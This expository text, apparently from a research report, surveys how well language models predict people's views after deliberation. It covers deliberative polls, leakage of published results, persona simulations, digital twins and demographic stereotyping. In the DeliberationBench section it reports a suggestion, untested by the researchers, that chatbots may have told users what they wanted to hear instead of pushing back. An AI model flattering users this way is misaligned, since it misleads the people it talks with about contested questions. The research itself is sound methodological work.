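Even then, a list of considerations doesn't predict what people would conclude, because two people can agree on all 30 points in a checklist and disagree about what the student should do if they weigh honesty and companionship differently. Kilov and colleagues compare moral reasoning with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Predicting idealized values is harder in one respect, because the model has to predict people's judgments after reflection has corrected such mistakes. A model that only imitates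 existing moral writing would tend to repeat those mistakes.

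## When a model may have read the results of public deliberation

In a deliberative poll, people answer a second survey after balanced briefing and discussion. Their answers are the closest thing researchers have to ground truth about what people would conclude after brief reflection. But organizers usually publish the results, so a model that predicts them correctly may just be recalling them from its training data.

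### Why these polls make attractive ground truth

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has since run more than 150 such polls. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the online version works. Polling firms recruit the participants, who receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal and then meet in groups of about 5 to 12. An automated moderator lets each speaker talk for up to 45 seconds at a time. Each group also drafts questions for a panel of experts. In many polls, a randomly chosen control group answers both surveys but does nothing else.

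Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) explain in *DeliberationBench* why the results deserve some authority. People who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree that hearing both sides and talking to opponents is a fair way to think about it. Participants also learn relevant facts, and when they change their minds, they mostly do so for reasons they accept. The second survey is therefore a plausible measure of reflective endorsement, meaning a person's acceptance of a view after a specified process of reflection. Researchers can use its results as the ground truth against which they score a model's predictions.

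The control group matters because answering a survey twice can change people's answers. In two polls that covered 32 countries, Goyal and colleagues found that people in the control group, who only took the surveys, tended to move closer together in their opinions. Those who deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others. Deliberation also more often changed who supported a proposal more than whom. If Ana supported a proposal more than Ben before the discussion, she was less likely to do so afterwards than she would have been in the control group. This was true for 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. A model that predicts only the average change can therefore miss much of how people's opinions changed.

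These polls have limits as an answer key. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this from a neutral standpoint. Results may also depend on who takes part. In a third poll, of US students and others at 38 colleges, Goyal and colleagues found that groups shifted further toward a proposal when their members had spoken more in its favor, especially when the speakers gave good reasons. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a second poll on the same question might give somewhat different results. A few sessions of discussion about policy also differ greatly from decades of reflection on values.

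### How the results reach a corpus

A poll's results can reach a training corpus in several forms, and they don't all reveal the same things.

| Source | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| News reports | Which side won, perhaps with one or two percentages |
| Organizers' reports | Average answers to each question before and after, sometimes by group |
| Academic papers | Broader patterns, such as whether the political parties moved closer together |
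| Data files | Individual answers, often under codes that mean little without a key |

Goyal and colleagues mention that technical reports for all three of their polls give results for each question and break them down by demographic group. A model trained on such a report could have learned the results in far more detail than a newspaper would provide. Data files are harder to learn from, because numbers under a heading such as "Q4A" may be of little use to a model unless the file also contains the wording of the question.

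Research on the polls adds more copies of their material. Hewitt and colleagues print the wording of all 65 proposals they studied and have put their data online, so later models may well train on both. An obscure poll can later become well known among researchers because it is a convenient benchmark.

### Conversations that move people as polls do

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues test whether chatbots change people's opinions in a beneficial way, using the opinion changes from deliberative polls as the standard. The 65 proposals come from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023 and cover taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and the design of chatbots.

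They then recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, had a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. The topic discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one said it changed their views.

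Where support for a proposal had risen in the polls, it also tended to rise after the discussions. The relationship was statistically significant for proposals about both US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant relationship (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that the content of the discussions mattered. This evidence is a little weaker because the control group was only a third as large, so a similar relationship would have been harder to detect in it. The low p-values indicate that chance is an unlikely explanation for the match between the discussions and the polls, but they don't measure how close the match was.

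The conversations with models did not reduce polarization. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but after the conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03). Opinions became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, while a person with opposing views would have pushed back.

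None of this evidence measures whether the models can predict what a deliberating public would conclude, because nobody asked them to. A model can shift people's opinions in some direction without being able to predict a poll's final result.

Hewitt and colleagues also report no check on whether the models had seen the poll results. Exposure is quite possible, since the report on the most recent of the four polls dates from 2024 and the models came out in 2025. That leaves at least three explanations for the match:

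- The models presented relevant facts and arguments, and people responded as they would have in a poll.
- The models had learned how the polls came out and leaned toward those conclusions.
- The models had political leanings from other sources that happened to point in the same direction as the polls.

The difference between the first two explanations may not matter much for judging chatbots' influence. If a model moves people toward what informed citizens concluded, one could welcome this even if the model got the conclusion from a report. But anyone who hopes the match would extend to questions nobody has deliberated on needs to know which explanation is right, because the model would have no report to learn from.

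Predicting unpublished subgroup results would be a cleaner test than predicting the published averages. For the proposals about US policy, Hewitt and colleagues could compare subgroups only by political party, because the organizers had not published results by other characteristics. If the organizers shared the results by age, for example, researchers could ask models to predict them. However, a model could still get close by repeating the published averages for every age group.

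Suppose support for a proposal rose by 0.8 points overall, 1.2 among younger people and 0.4 among older people. A model that has memorized only the overall figure and predicts 0.8 for both groups is off by just 0.4 points for each. Researchers should therefore score the model on the difference between the two groups' increases. The actual difference was 0.8 points, while the model's predictions imply a difference of zero.

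### Simulated citizens who don't need each other

Another approach is to have language models act as the participants. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They wrote persona prompts for 640 fictional Koreans, each telling a model to answer as the person described. The models then answered eight two-option policy questions from two national surveys.

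The personas' answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, nearly every persona played by GPT-6-sol, the main model in the experiment, preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of people. On financial support for families, 56% of people favored tax benefits over cash, compared with 11% of the personas.

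The personas also failed to show which groups were more supportive. When the survey found that one group, such as women, favored an option more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties. No model got more than 51 right. Some of the differences were tiny, so a model could miss their direction without being badly wrong. But when Jang and colleagues looked only at the 39 differences of more than 5 points, GPT-6-sol got 14 right and 19 backwards.

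Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, usually three on each side, and had them debate for three rounds. The transcripts looked like good deliberation. The personas gave reasons and answered one another, and 41–50% of them, depending on the model, ended up on the other side.

To find out whether the discussion caused these changes, the researchers reran the debates but let each agent see only its own earlier contributions. Even then, 39–44% of the agents changed sides. In five of the six models, a group's final balance of opinion differed from that in the original debates by less than half an agent out of six on average. The others' arguments did have some effect in individual groups, mostly on the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's personas fairly evenly. Overall, however, the agents seem to have drifted toward a position that the model favored, regardless of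 what the others said.

The changes were also easy to prevent. When one line in the first-round prompt reminded each agent which side it supported, the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that switched sides fell from about half to zero. People can be stubborn too, but whether a simulated public changes its mind shouldn't depend on a single line of instructions.

### A poll whose outcome the models knew

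Jang and colleagues also compared the agents with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The committee in charge released individual records from the first survey. The researchers used 498 of them to create agents with a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six.

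The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side. For the last column, the researchers repeated the first survey with an invented name for the plant.

| | First survey | After information | After discussion | First survey, plant renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
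| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 14.5 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 90.4 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. The information stage slightly increased support for resuming in the real panel but lowered it in five of the six models. Sealed monologues again gave results similar to those of the debates.

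The agents also gave little weight to arguments from their peers. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label on it. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 18% switched sides when the label named another participant as the source, compared with 75% when there was no label and 93% when the label presented the argument as the agent's own last statement. A simulation is a poor model of public deliberation if its agents find an argument much less persuasive because another citizen made it.

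Yet when Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, without a persona, how the real poll had ended, every model answered correctly that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The result had been public for years, but the models' responses in persona didn't reflect it. In the terms that Gao and colleagues use for financial forecasts, the memory was strong but had little effect on the prediction. So a model can make a wrong prediction even when it has seen the published result.

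Jang and colleagues conclude that memory of the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch, because renaming the plant brought no model's final result more than 2 points closer to the real one. However, memory may still have affected some of the answers. With the invented name, support for resuming in the first survey fell in five of the six models, by 4 to 26 points, as would be expected if the real name had triggered recall of the panel's decision to resume. The models could also have associated the name with news about the plant or its half-finished buildings. Still, the fact that the original answers were wrong doesn't show that they were unaffected by memory.

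The percentages in the table also leave out the largest change in the real poll, which was the fall in undecided panelists from 35.8% to 3.3%. When undecided panelists are included, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The simulations reproduced some of this. In every model, when agents could reserve judgment, fewer were undecided after the debate than before. Even so, at least 13% of the agents would have needed to give a different final answer to match the panel, compared with about 3% from sampling error alone.

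The simulated poll may have put the models at a disadvantage because it involved much less deliberation than the real one. The panel had three days of deliberation with expert presentations, moderators and time for questions, while the agents read two short paragraphs and spoke three times. The models also ran with reasoning turned off. A model might do better if asked directly what such a panel would conclude, instead of role-playing 498 citizens. But that question is useless as a test for the Shin-Kori poll, because the models can already recall the result.

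### How researchers check for memory

Other researchers who use models to predict human behavior have tried to rule out recall in several ways. One is to compare published results with unpublished ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, and the difference in their answers is the effect. The researchers had GPT-4 play many different Americans under each condition and calculated the effects from its answers. These predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters.

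Some of the experiments had not been published or posted by GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain no text, so it could not have read their results. The journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlation remained high for these experiments. This is the best evidence in this area that a model can predict how people will respond to new information without having read the results.

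The research does not show that a model could predict the results of deliberation, because reading a message for a minute is very different from spending a weekend discussing it with people who disagree. The economist Bickley also notes in a commentary on the research that the model's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. An error of this kind can change the conclusion of a deliberative poll. If support for a proposal rises from 45% to 49%, a model that doubles the effect predicts a majority of 53%.

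A related method is to test a model on papers published after its knowledge cutoff. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) did this in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, which covers experiments in real-world settings, such as tests of how housing vouchers affect employment. They collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers. For each conclusion, a model had to choose between the real one, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time. Its knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and its accuracy was higher for papers from 2024 than for those from any earlier year.

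If GPT-4o had been recalling results, its accuracy should have been lower on the newer papers. But economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the 2024 results. Researchers who use this method should go by the date a result first appeared anywhere. The same applies to deliberative polls, whose organizers may announce the main result months before they publish the full report.

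Chen and colleagues also asked each question 20 times. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A model that repeatedly gives the same answer may therefore still be wrong.

Researchers can also ask a model directly what it remembers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had models reanalyze the data from 180 published studies. Because the models might have seen the results in training, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 only each paper's reference and tested claim, then asked whether it knew the paper, which direction the effect went, and what the exact statistics were. The model reported knowing 14 of the papers, and none of the effect sizes it gave was close to the published one.

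The papers date from 2009 to 2018, so the training data probably included many of them, or at least discussions of them. This fits with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a few copies of mathematics problems in the training data were not enough for a model to reproduce the answers. A famous poll such as Shin-Kori is different because many people wrote about it.

However, a direct question detects only what a model can state outright. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that having seen a study could still help a model in subtler ways, such as in choosing a suitable analysis. Their prompt also told the model not to guess, which may have hidden weak memories. A researcher could ask for guesses instead and check whether they are better than those of a similar model trained before the study came out.

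Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models predict each country's average answer in a 125-country survey. The survey asked people how many of their fellow citizens would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. To check for memorization, the researchers asked the models directly to recall the data, compared versions trained before and after the survey's publication, and tested whether models with more opportunity to have seen the data did better. They found little evidence of memorized values.

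The simplest check was to give the models only the names of the countries, which would be enough for a model that remembered the survey. The predictions were off by 8 to 13 points on average and had almost no correlation with the real answers (between −0.12 and 0.10). When the prompt included how many people in each country were actually willing to give, the correlations rose to about 0.5 to 0.7. The models were apparently using that figure rather than memory.

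This experiment also shows that a small error can be misleading. Given all the available information, the best model, a version of Claude, was off by 5.1 points on average, while guessing 41% for every country would have been off by 5.4. Predictions of deliberative polls also need to be compared with a simple guess. During the Shin-Kori panel's three days of deliberation, support for resuming among those who chose a side went from 59.3% to 59.2%, so a model that always predicts no change would have been off by only 0.1 points.

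Researchers can check whether a model remembers a poll's results in two complementary ways, by giving it only the poll's name or by hiding the name. If the model predicts the results from the poll's title and date alone, it is probably recalling them. If its predictions get much worse when researchers change the name but keep all the relevant facts, it was probably relying partly on memory. Neither check is perfect for deliberative polls. The title often reveals the topic, which may be enough to predict the results without recalling them, and a model may recognize a famous case under any name.

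### Predictions registered before the poll

All these checks try to establish afterwards what a model knew. It would be simpler to have the model make its predictions before the poll takes place, when nobody knows the results. Researchers could do this with any of the polls that organizers hold each year:

1. The organizers finish the survey questions and the briefing materials.
2. Researchers choose a model whose weights will not change and cut off its internet access.
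3. They give it the questions, the briefing materials and the results of the first survey. It predicts the second survey for the participants and for the control group.
4. They deposit the predictions with a third party before the first discussion and keep them secret until the second survey is over, so that the predictions can't influence the participants.
5. They publish everything, including predictions that turned out badly.

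The model could not have read the results, so the covered share of the test in the leakage bias formula would be zero for the results themselves, though not for other writing about the same issues.

The model should predict the effect of deliberation, measured as the change among participants minus the change in the control group. Researchers would compare its predictions with those of people forecasting the same poll and with simple rules, such as predicting no change or repeating the change from the last poll on a similar question, which the model may have read about. If the model can't beat the rule that repeats the earlier change, it may only be recalling that result and applying it to a new group of people.

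Researchers would also need to know how precise the answer key is. Suppose that 500 people deliberate and 500 serve as controls, and that individual changes on the 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The margin of error for the effect of deliberation is then about ±0.3 points. If the true effect on a question is only 0.2 points, the poll may get the direction wrong, and a model shouldn't lose credit for disagreeing with it. A single poll also covers only a few topics. Forty questions about chatbots are not independent tests, so researchers would need to repeat the exercise over several polls.

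The same design would improve DeliberationBench. Researchers could have people discuss the proposals with a model before the poll, then check afterward whether their opinions had moved in the same direction as those of the poll's participants. The model could not have learned the results in advance, so any match would need another explanation.

A registered prediction can still draw on what people have already written about the subject. To see how much the model depends on this writing, organizers could include some questions that hardly anyone has written about, such as a dispute over parking rules in one town or a proposal drafted for the occasion. If the model predicted changes in opinion on these questions about as well as on familiar ones, it would have shown some grasp of how people respond to reasons. If it did well only on the familiar ones, there would be little reason to trust it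 on questions that nobody has thought about yet.

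## Demographic stereotypes in predictions of an individual's reflective views

A registered prediction can also cover individual participants. Their answers cannot be in the model's training data, but the model may still predict them by recalling patterns about demographic groups. If a prompt describes a participant as a 67-year-old Republican man who left school at 18, the model can predict his view of a carbon tax from what people have written about older Republican men. Such a prediction can be correct even if the model has learned nothing about him or about how people reflect. Checks on whether the model remembers the poll don't detect this recall, because the pattern was in print long before the poll took place.

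### What simple rules can score

Suppose 1,000 people of the same age, sex, party and education say whether they endorse a view, deliberate, and answer again. Both times 700 endorse it, but 100 people have given up the view and 100 others have adopted it.

| Prediction | Correct final answers | Correlation with final answers | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone endorses the view | 70% | None | 0 |
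| Nobody changes | 80% | 0.52 | 0 |
| A model that flags 60% of those who change and 10% of those who don't | 84% | 0.64 | 50 points |

Always predicting endorsement is 70% accurate but doesn't identify any of the 300 people who disagree. Always predicting no change is 80% accurate because only 20% of people change their minds. The model in the last row partly predicts who will change, yet its accuracy is only 4 points higher.

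Researchers can make the difference clearer by measuring accuracy beyond a simple rule:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{rule}}}{A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{rule}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{model}}$ is the model's accuracy, $A_{\text{rule}}$ is the accuracy of the best simple rule, such as giving each person the most common answer in their group, and $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is how often people give the same answer when asked again soon afterwards. If people in the example repeat their final answer 90% of the time, the model's $S$ is 4/10, or 40%. A model that knows only demographics will usually score well below 100%. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that people with the same demographics can respond differently to the same question.

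Another measure is the correlation within groups:

$$r_{\text{within}}=\operatorname{corr}\big(y_i-\bar y_{g(i)},\;\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y}_{g(i)}\big)$$

This measure subtracts the average answer in person $i$'s group, $\bar y_{g(i)}$, from that person's answer $y_i$, does the same for the predictions $\hat y_i$, and correlates the results. Without the subtraction, a model that predicts only the average difference between Republicans and Democrats would show a positive correlation. In the example everyone belongs to one group, so the table's correlations are already within-group. The no-change rule, which repeats each person's first answer, still reaches a correlation of 0.52, so this measure isn't enough when the model has access to those answers.

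The change score in the last column addresses that problem. It is the share of changers for whom the model predicts a change, minus the same share among non-changers. It compares only people in the same group who gave the same first answer. Both simple rules score zero. Matching on the first answer matters because extreme answers tend to move toward the average, a pattern Goyal and colleagues found to be slightly stronger after deliberation than in control groups. A rule that moved every extreme answer toward the middle would predict many changes without using any information about the person beyond their first answer.

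On a numerical scale, the no-change rule's average error equals the average size of people's changes. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with chatbot conversations, people's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on proposals about US policy and 1.30 on proposals about chatbots. A model given the first answers would need a lower average error than these to show that it had predicted anything about the changes.

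### Demographics and interviews

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) popularized using demographic descriptions to simulate survey respondents. They gave a language model people's characteristics and compared its predictions of their votes with their actual votes. This was a favorable test, because a person's party strongly predicts their vote. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) covered far more topics. It compared the distributions of models' and people's answers to 1,498 questions from Pew surveys, according to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026). The models' opinions were closer to those of some demographic groups than others.

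Matching a group's distribution of answers does not show that a model can predict each individual's answer. If five people in a group of ten say yes and five say no, a model that predicts the opposite answer for each person matches the distribution but gets all ten people wrong.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model could predict an individual's survey answers. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a model and told it to answer as that person. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. These interview-based agents gave the participant's answer 69% of the time, which was 85% as often as participants repeated their own answers after two weeks.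 Agents given only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on this relative measure.

A 2026 revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, shows how little that 71% means. For comparison, it includes a rule that gives everyone the most common answer to each question.

| Prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
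| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated from the average accuracies. Demographics improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a rule that used no personal information. The person's own words improved it much more, which is the best evidence here that a model can do better than a stereotype. The demographic agents also agreed more often with a simulation that had no personal information (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed less often with the simulation (64%) than with the person (73%).

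However, part of this improvement comes from finding answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely matched interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and the answers to about four in ten could be inferred. A transcript recorded before deliberation cannot contain the views a person will hold afterwards, so a model would have to infer them. The richer prompts also did not improve predictions of how people would behave in games with real money, where no version of the simulation had a smaller error than predicting the average choice. Three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations after they had designed the experiment and collected the data.

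### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model set up to answer as a particular person, usually from a large record of that person's earlier answers. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset for building them, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the first twins built from it were about 72% accurate, or 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

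In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers.

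| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences improved accuracy over demographics by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. They did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

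The two measures can disagree because accuracy depends on how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while correlation depends on who scores higher than whom. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is equally far off, but it correctly predicts who feels less in control.

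*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes the correlation across people for one question from the correlation across questions for one person. Some papers report the correlation across questions, which can make a model look much better. Nearly everyone rates honesty above theft, so a model that gives everyone the same average answers can do well on this measure. Only the correlation across people shows whether the model can tell them apart.

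The twins also showed signs of recall. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins reproduced this default effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in a new one. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage from the training data.

Most of their results use GPT-4.1, but other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall. The best correlation from any version was 0.232. Park and colleagues' better results may be partly due to a newer model, but their questions were also closer to what participants had already said. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model predicted people's missing answers well but did worse on questions that nobody had been asked, and predicting a person's view after long reflection is the harder kind of task.

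### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. A model misportrays a group when its answers do not represent the members' perspectives, and flattens it when it makes the members seem more alike than they are. Training on text plausibly explains both problems, since outsiders write much of the text about a group, and a model that always gives the most likely answer leaves out members who would answer differently.

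Flattening can be severe. When Jang and colleagues gave simulated Koreans the original survey questions, two personas with the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, also says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

Models can exaggerate the differences between groups at the same time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models simulate respondents to two surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. This share is

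$$\eta^2=\frac{B}{B+W}$$

where $B$ is the variation between groups and $W$ is the variation within them. Flattening reduces $W$, and larger gaps between groups increase $B$. Suppose real people have a $B$ of 1.5 and a $W$ of 98.5. If a model makes the gaps four times as large, $B$ rises sixteenfold to 24, because it depends on the square of the gap. If $W$ also falls to 12, the share is 24/36, or 67%. The fourfold gap is not far-fetched, since Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that models inflated gaps between groups two- to fourfold on a related task.

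A simulation can match how a group answers each question but still combine those answers in ways that don't resemble real people. Kumagae and Kaneko represented each person by their answers to 100 questions and measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated person with the same characteristics. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for pairs of real people. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers the group as well as another sample of humans would. On World Values Survey questions, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A generator that drew each answer separately from the group's real distribution, ignoring how one person's answers fit together, scored 1.16. This generator had access to the real answers, which gave it an advantage, but it used no information about any individual. With more reasoning or a longer record of earlier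 answers, some models' scores fell to about the generator's level.

Further training on real responses can reduce these distortions. Kolluri and colleagues finetuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. In new studies, their best model's predicted response distributions were 26% closer to people's than before finetuning. That helps with estimating how opinions are spread across a population, but it doesn't show that the model can predict which opinions a particular person holds.

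### Where reflection leads people away from their group

A person's reflective view may differ from the views of people like them. For example, a churchgoing rancher might oppose a carbon tax, as most of her neighbors do. During a deliberative poll, she might then hear a hydrologist explain falling groundwater, think of the well that ran dry on her land, and end up supporting the tax. A model that predicts her view from her party and occupation would correctly predict her initial opposition but not the view she reached on reflection.

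Goyal and colleagues found that deliberation changes which people support a proposal more strongly than others. A model can't predict these changes by adding the average shift to everyone's first answer, because that keeps people in the same order. It needs some information about what each person found convincing.

The written record also contains far more about people's ordinary opinions than about their considered ones. Pollsters publish what churchgoing ranchers think about taxes, but very few such ranchers have published what they concluded after months of study. A group pattern that a model learned from ordinary polls therefore describes what people think before they reflect. Likewise, knowing what travelers usually drink might help a model predict that Railton's Lonnie would ask for milk, but not that he would choose clear fluids if he knew he was dehydrated.

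Philosophers leave a much better record of their reflection, but models seem to stereotype them too. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated too strongly. Finetuning only partly fixed this. A model might predict, for example, that a philosopher who judges actions by their consequences also holds every other view common among such philosophers. Real philosophers often reject some of those views, and these may be the issues they have thought about hardest.

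These errors fall on people who disagree with most of their group. In the example of 1,000 similar people, predicting the majority view for everyone gets all 300 dissenters wrong and everyone else right. An estimate of a society's idealized values based on such predictions would leave out the dissenters within each group.

### Group patterns as a starting point

If a forecaster knows only someone's demographics, the best single guess is the most common answer among people who share them. A good forecaster would start with that guess and rely on it less as she learned more about the person. On this view, a model that relies on demographics is making a reasonable inference.

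Some of the evidence against models is weaker if we judge their outputs as forecasts rather than as simulated people. If a forecaster knows only people's politics and correctly gives each person their group's average, politics will explain all the variation in her predictions ($\eta^2$ = 100%), even if it explains 1.5% of the variation in real opinions. So the 67% figure shows that the simulated population is unrealistic, but not that the predictions are bad. Peng and colleagues also found that twins given all of a person's answers were closer to twins given only demographics than to the real person (an average distance of 0.132 against 0.252). Good forecasts could show this pattern too, because cautious guesses vary less than people's actual answers.

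Comparing the models with other sources of the same information is a fairer test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng made a lookup table of the most common answers from people with given demographics. On the American survey, the models at best matched the table, and on the international one they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Where real survey data exists, it is a better demographic starting point than a model's predictions.

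Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, estimate how much such data a model can replace. They define its equivalent sample size as

$$N^*=\min\{N : e_N\le e_{\text{LLM}}\}$$

where $e_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model's error and $e_N$ is the expected error of a standard statistical method trained on $N$ people. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of Americans from a household survey whose data came out after the model's training cutoff. The table gives lower limits at 95% confidence, using random forests, a method that averages many decision trees.

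| Outcome | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|
| Owning a home | At least 590 people |
| Drinking alcohol | At least 41 |
| Hourly wage | At least 17 |
| Smoking | At least 1 |

The model's knowledge was as useful as a substantial survey for predicting homeownership, but the researchers couldn't show that it was more useful than a single observation for predicting smoking, even though the model was right about smoking about 77% of the time. When most people don't smoke, a method that predicts that nobody smokes, based on one non-smoker, will also be right most of the time.

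Attitudes may depend less on demographics than these circumstances and habits do. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) found that age, gender, education and job details were of limited help in predicting most workplace attitudes, although job satisfaction was an exception. Researchers could calculate the model's equivalent sample size for reflective views by training a statistical method on deliberative poll results. If that size were 20, it would be better to recruit more participants.

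*BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which predicted whether people would believe particular news claims, provides the strongest support for using group patterns. Demographic labels alone made predictions worse than no personal information. But adding the demographic group's typical beliefs, taken from a survey, raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6% on one dataset and from 88.9% to 90.9% on another. These group beliefs helped more than knowing two of the person's earlier judgments. The comparison somewhat favored the group beliefs, since the researchers reported whichever category of belief worked best, and two judgments reveal little about a person. Still, it shows that accurate information about a group can be more useful than a little information about an individual.

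The pattern has to be accurate, and a plausible one may not be. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a preregistered test in which simulated respondents ranked questions by their average answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the simulation predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations. Real respondents' answers, which were needed to detect the error, showed a difference of 0.11 in the other direction, perhaps because of differences in access to air conditioning.

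### Changing the label and keeping the person's words

Researchers can test how much a prediction depends on demographics by changing a person's demographic labels while keeping the person's own statements. For example, they might keep the rancher's account of her dry well and change only her party and age. If the model's prediction of her final view flips, the model was relying heavily on those labels. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a version of this test, changing one fact in a profile, such as gender or education, and comparing the resulting shift in the model's answers with the difference between real groups.

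How much the prediction should shift depends on what other information the model has about the person. Men and women in a survey also differ in income, work and experience, while swapping the gender in a profile keeps these the same. The shift should therefore usually be smaller than the raw difference between the groups. If the person has explained her position on the question being predicted, the shift should be close to zero.

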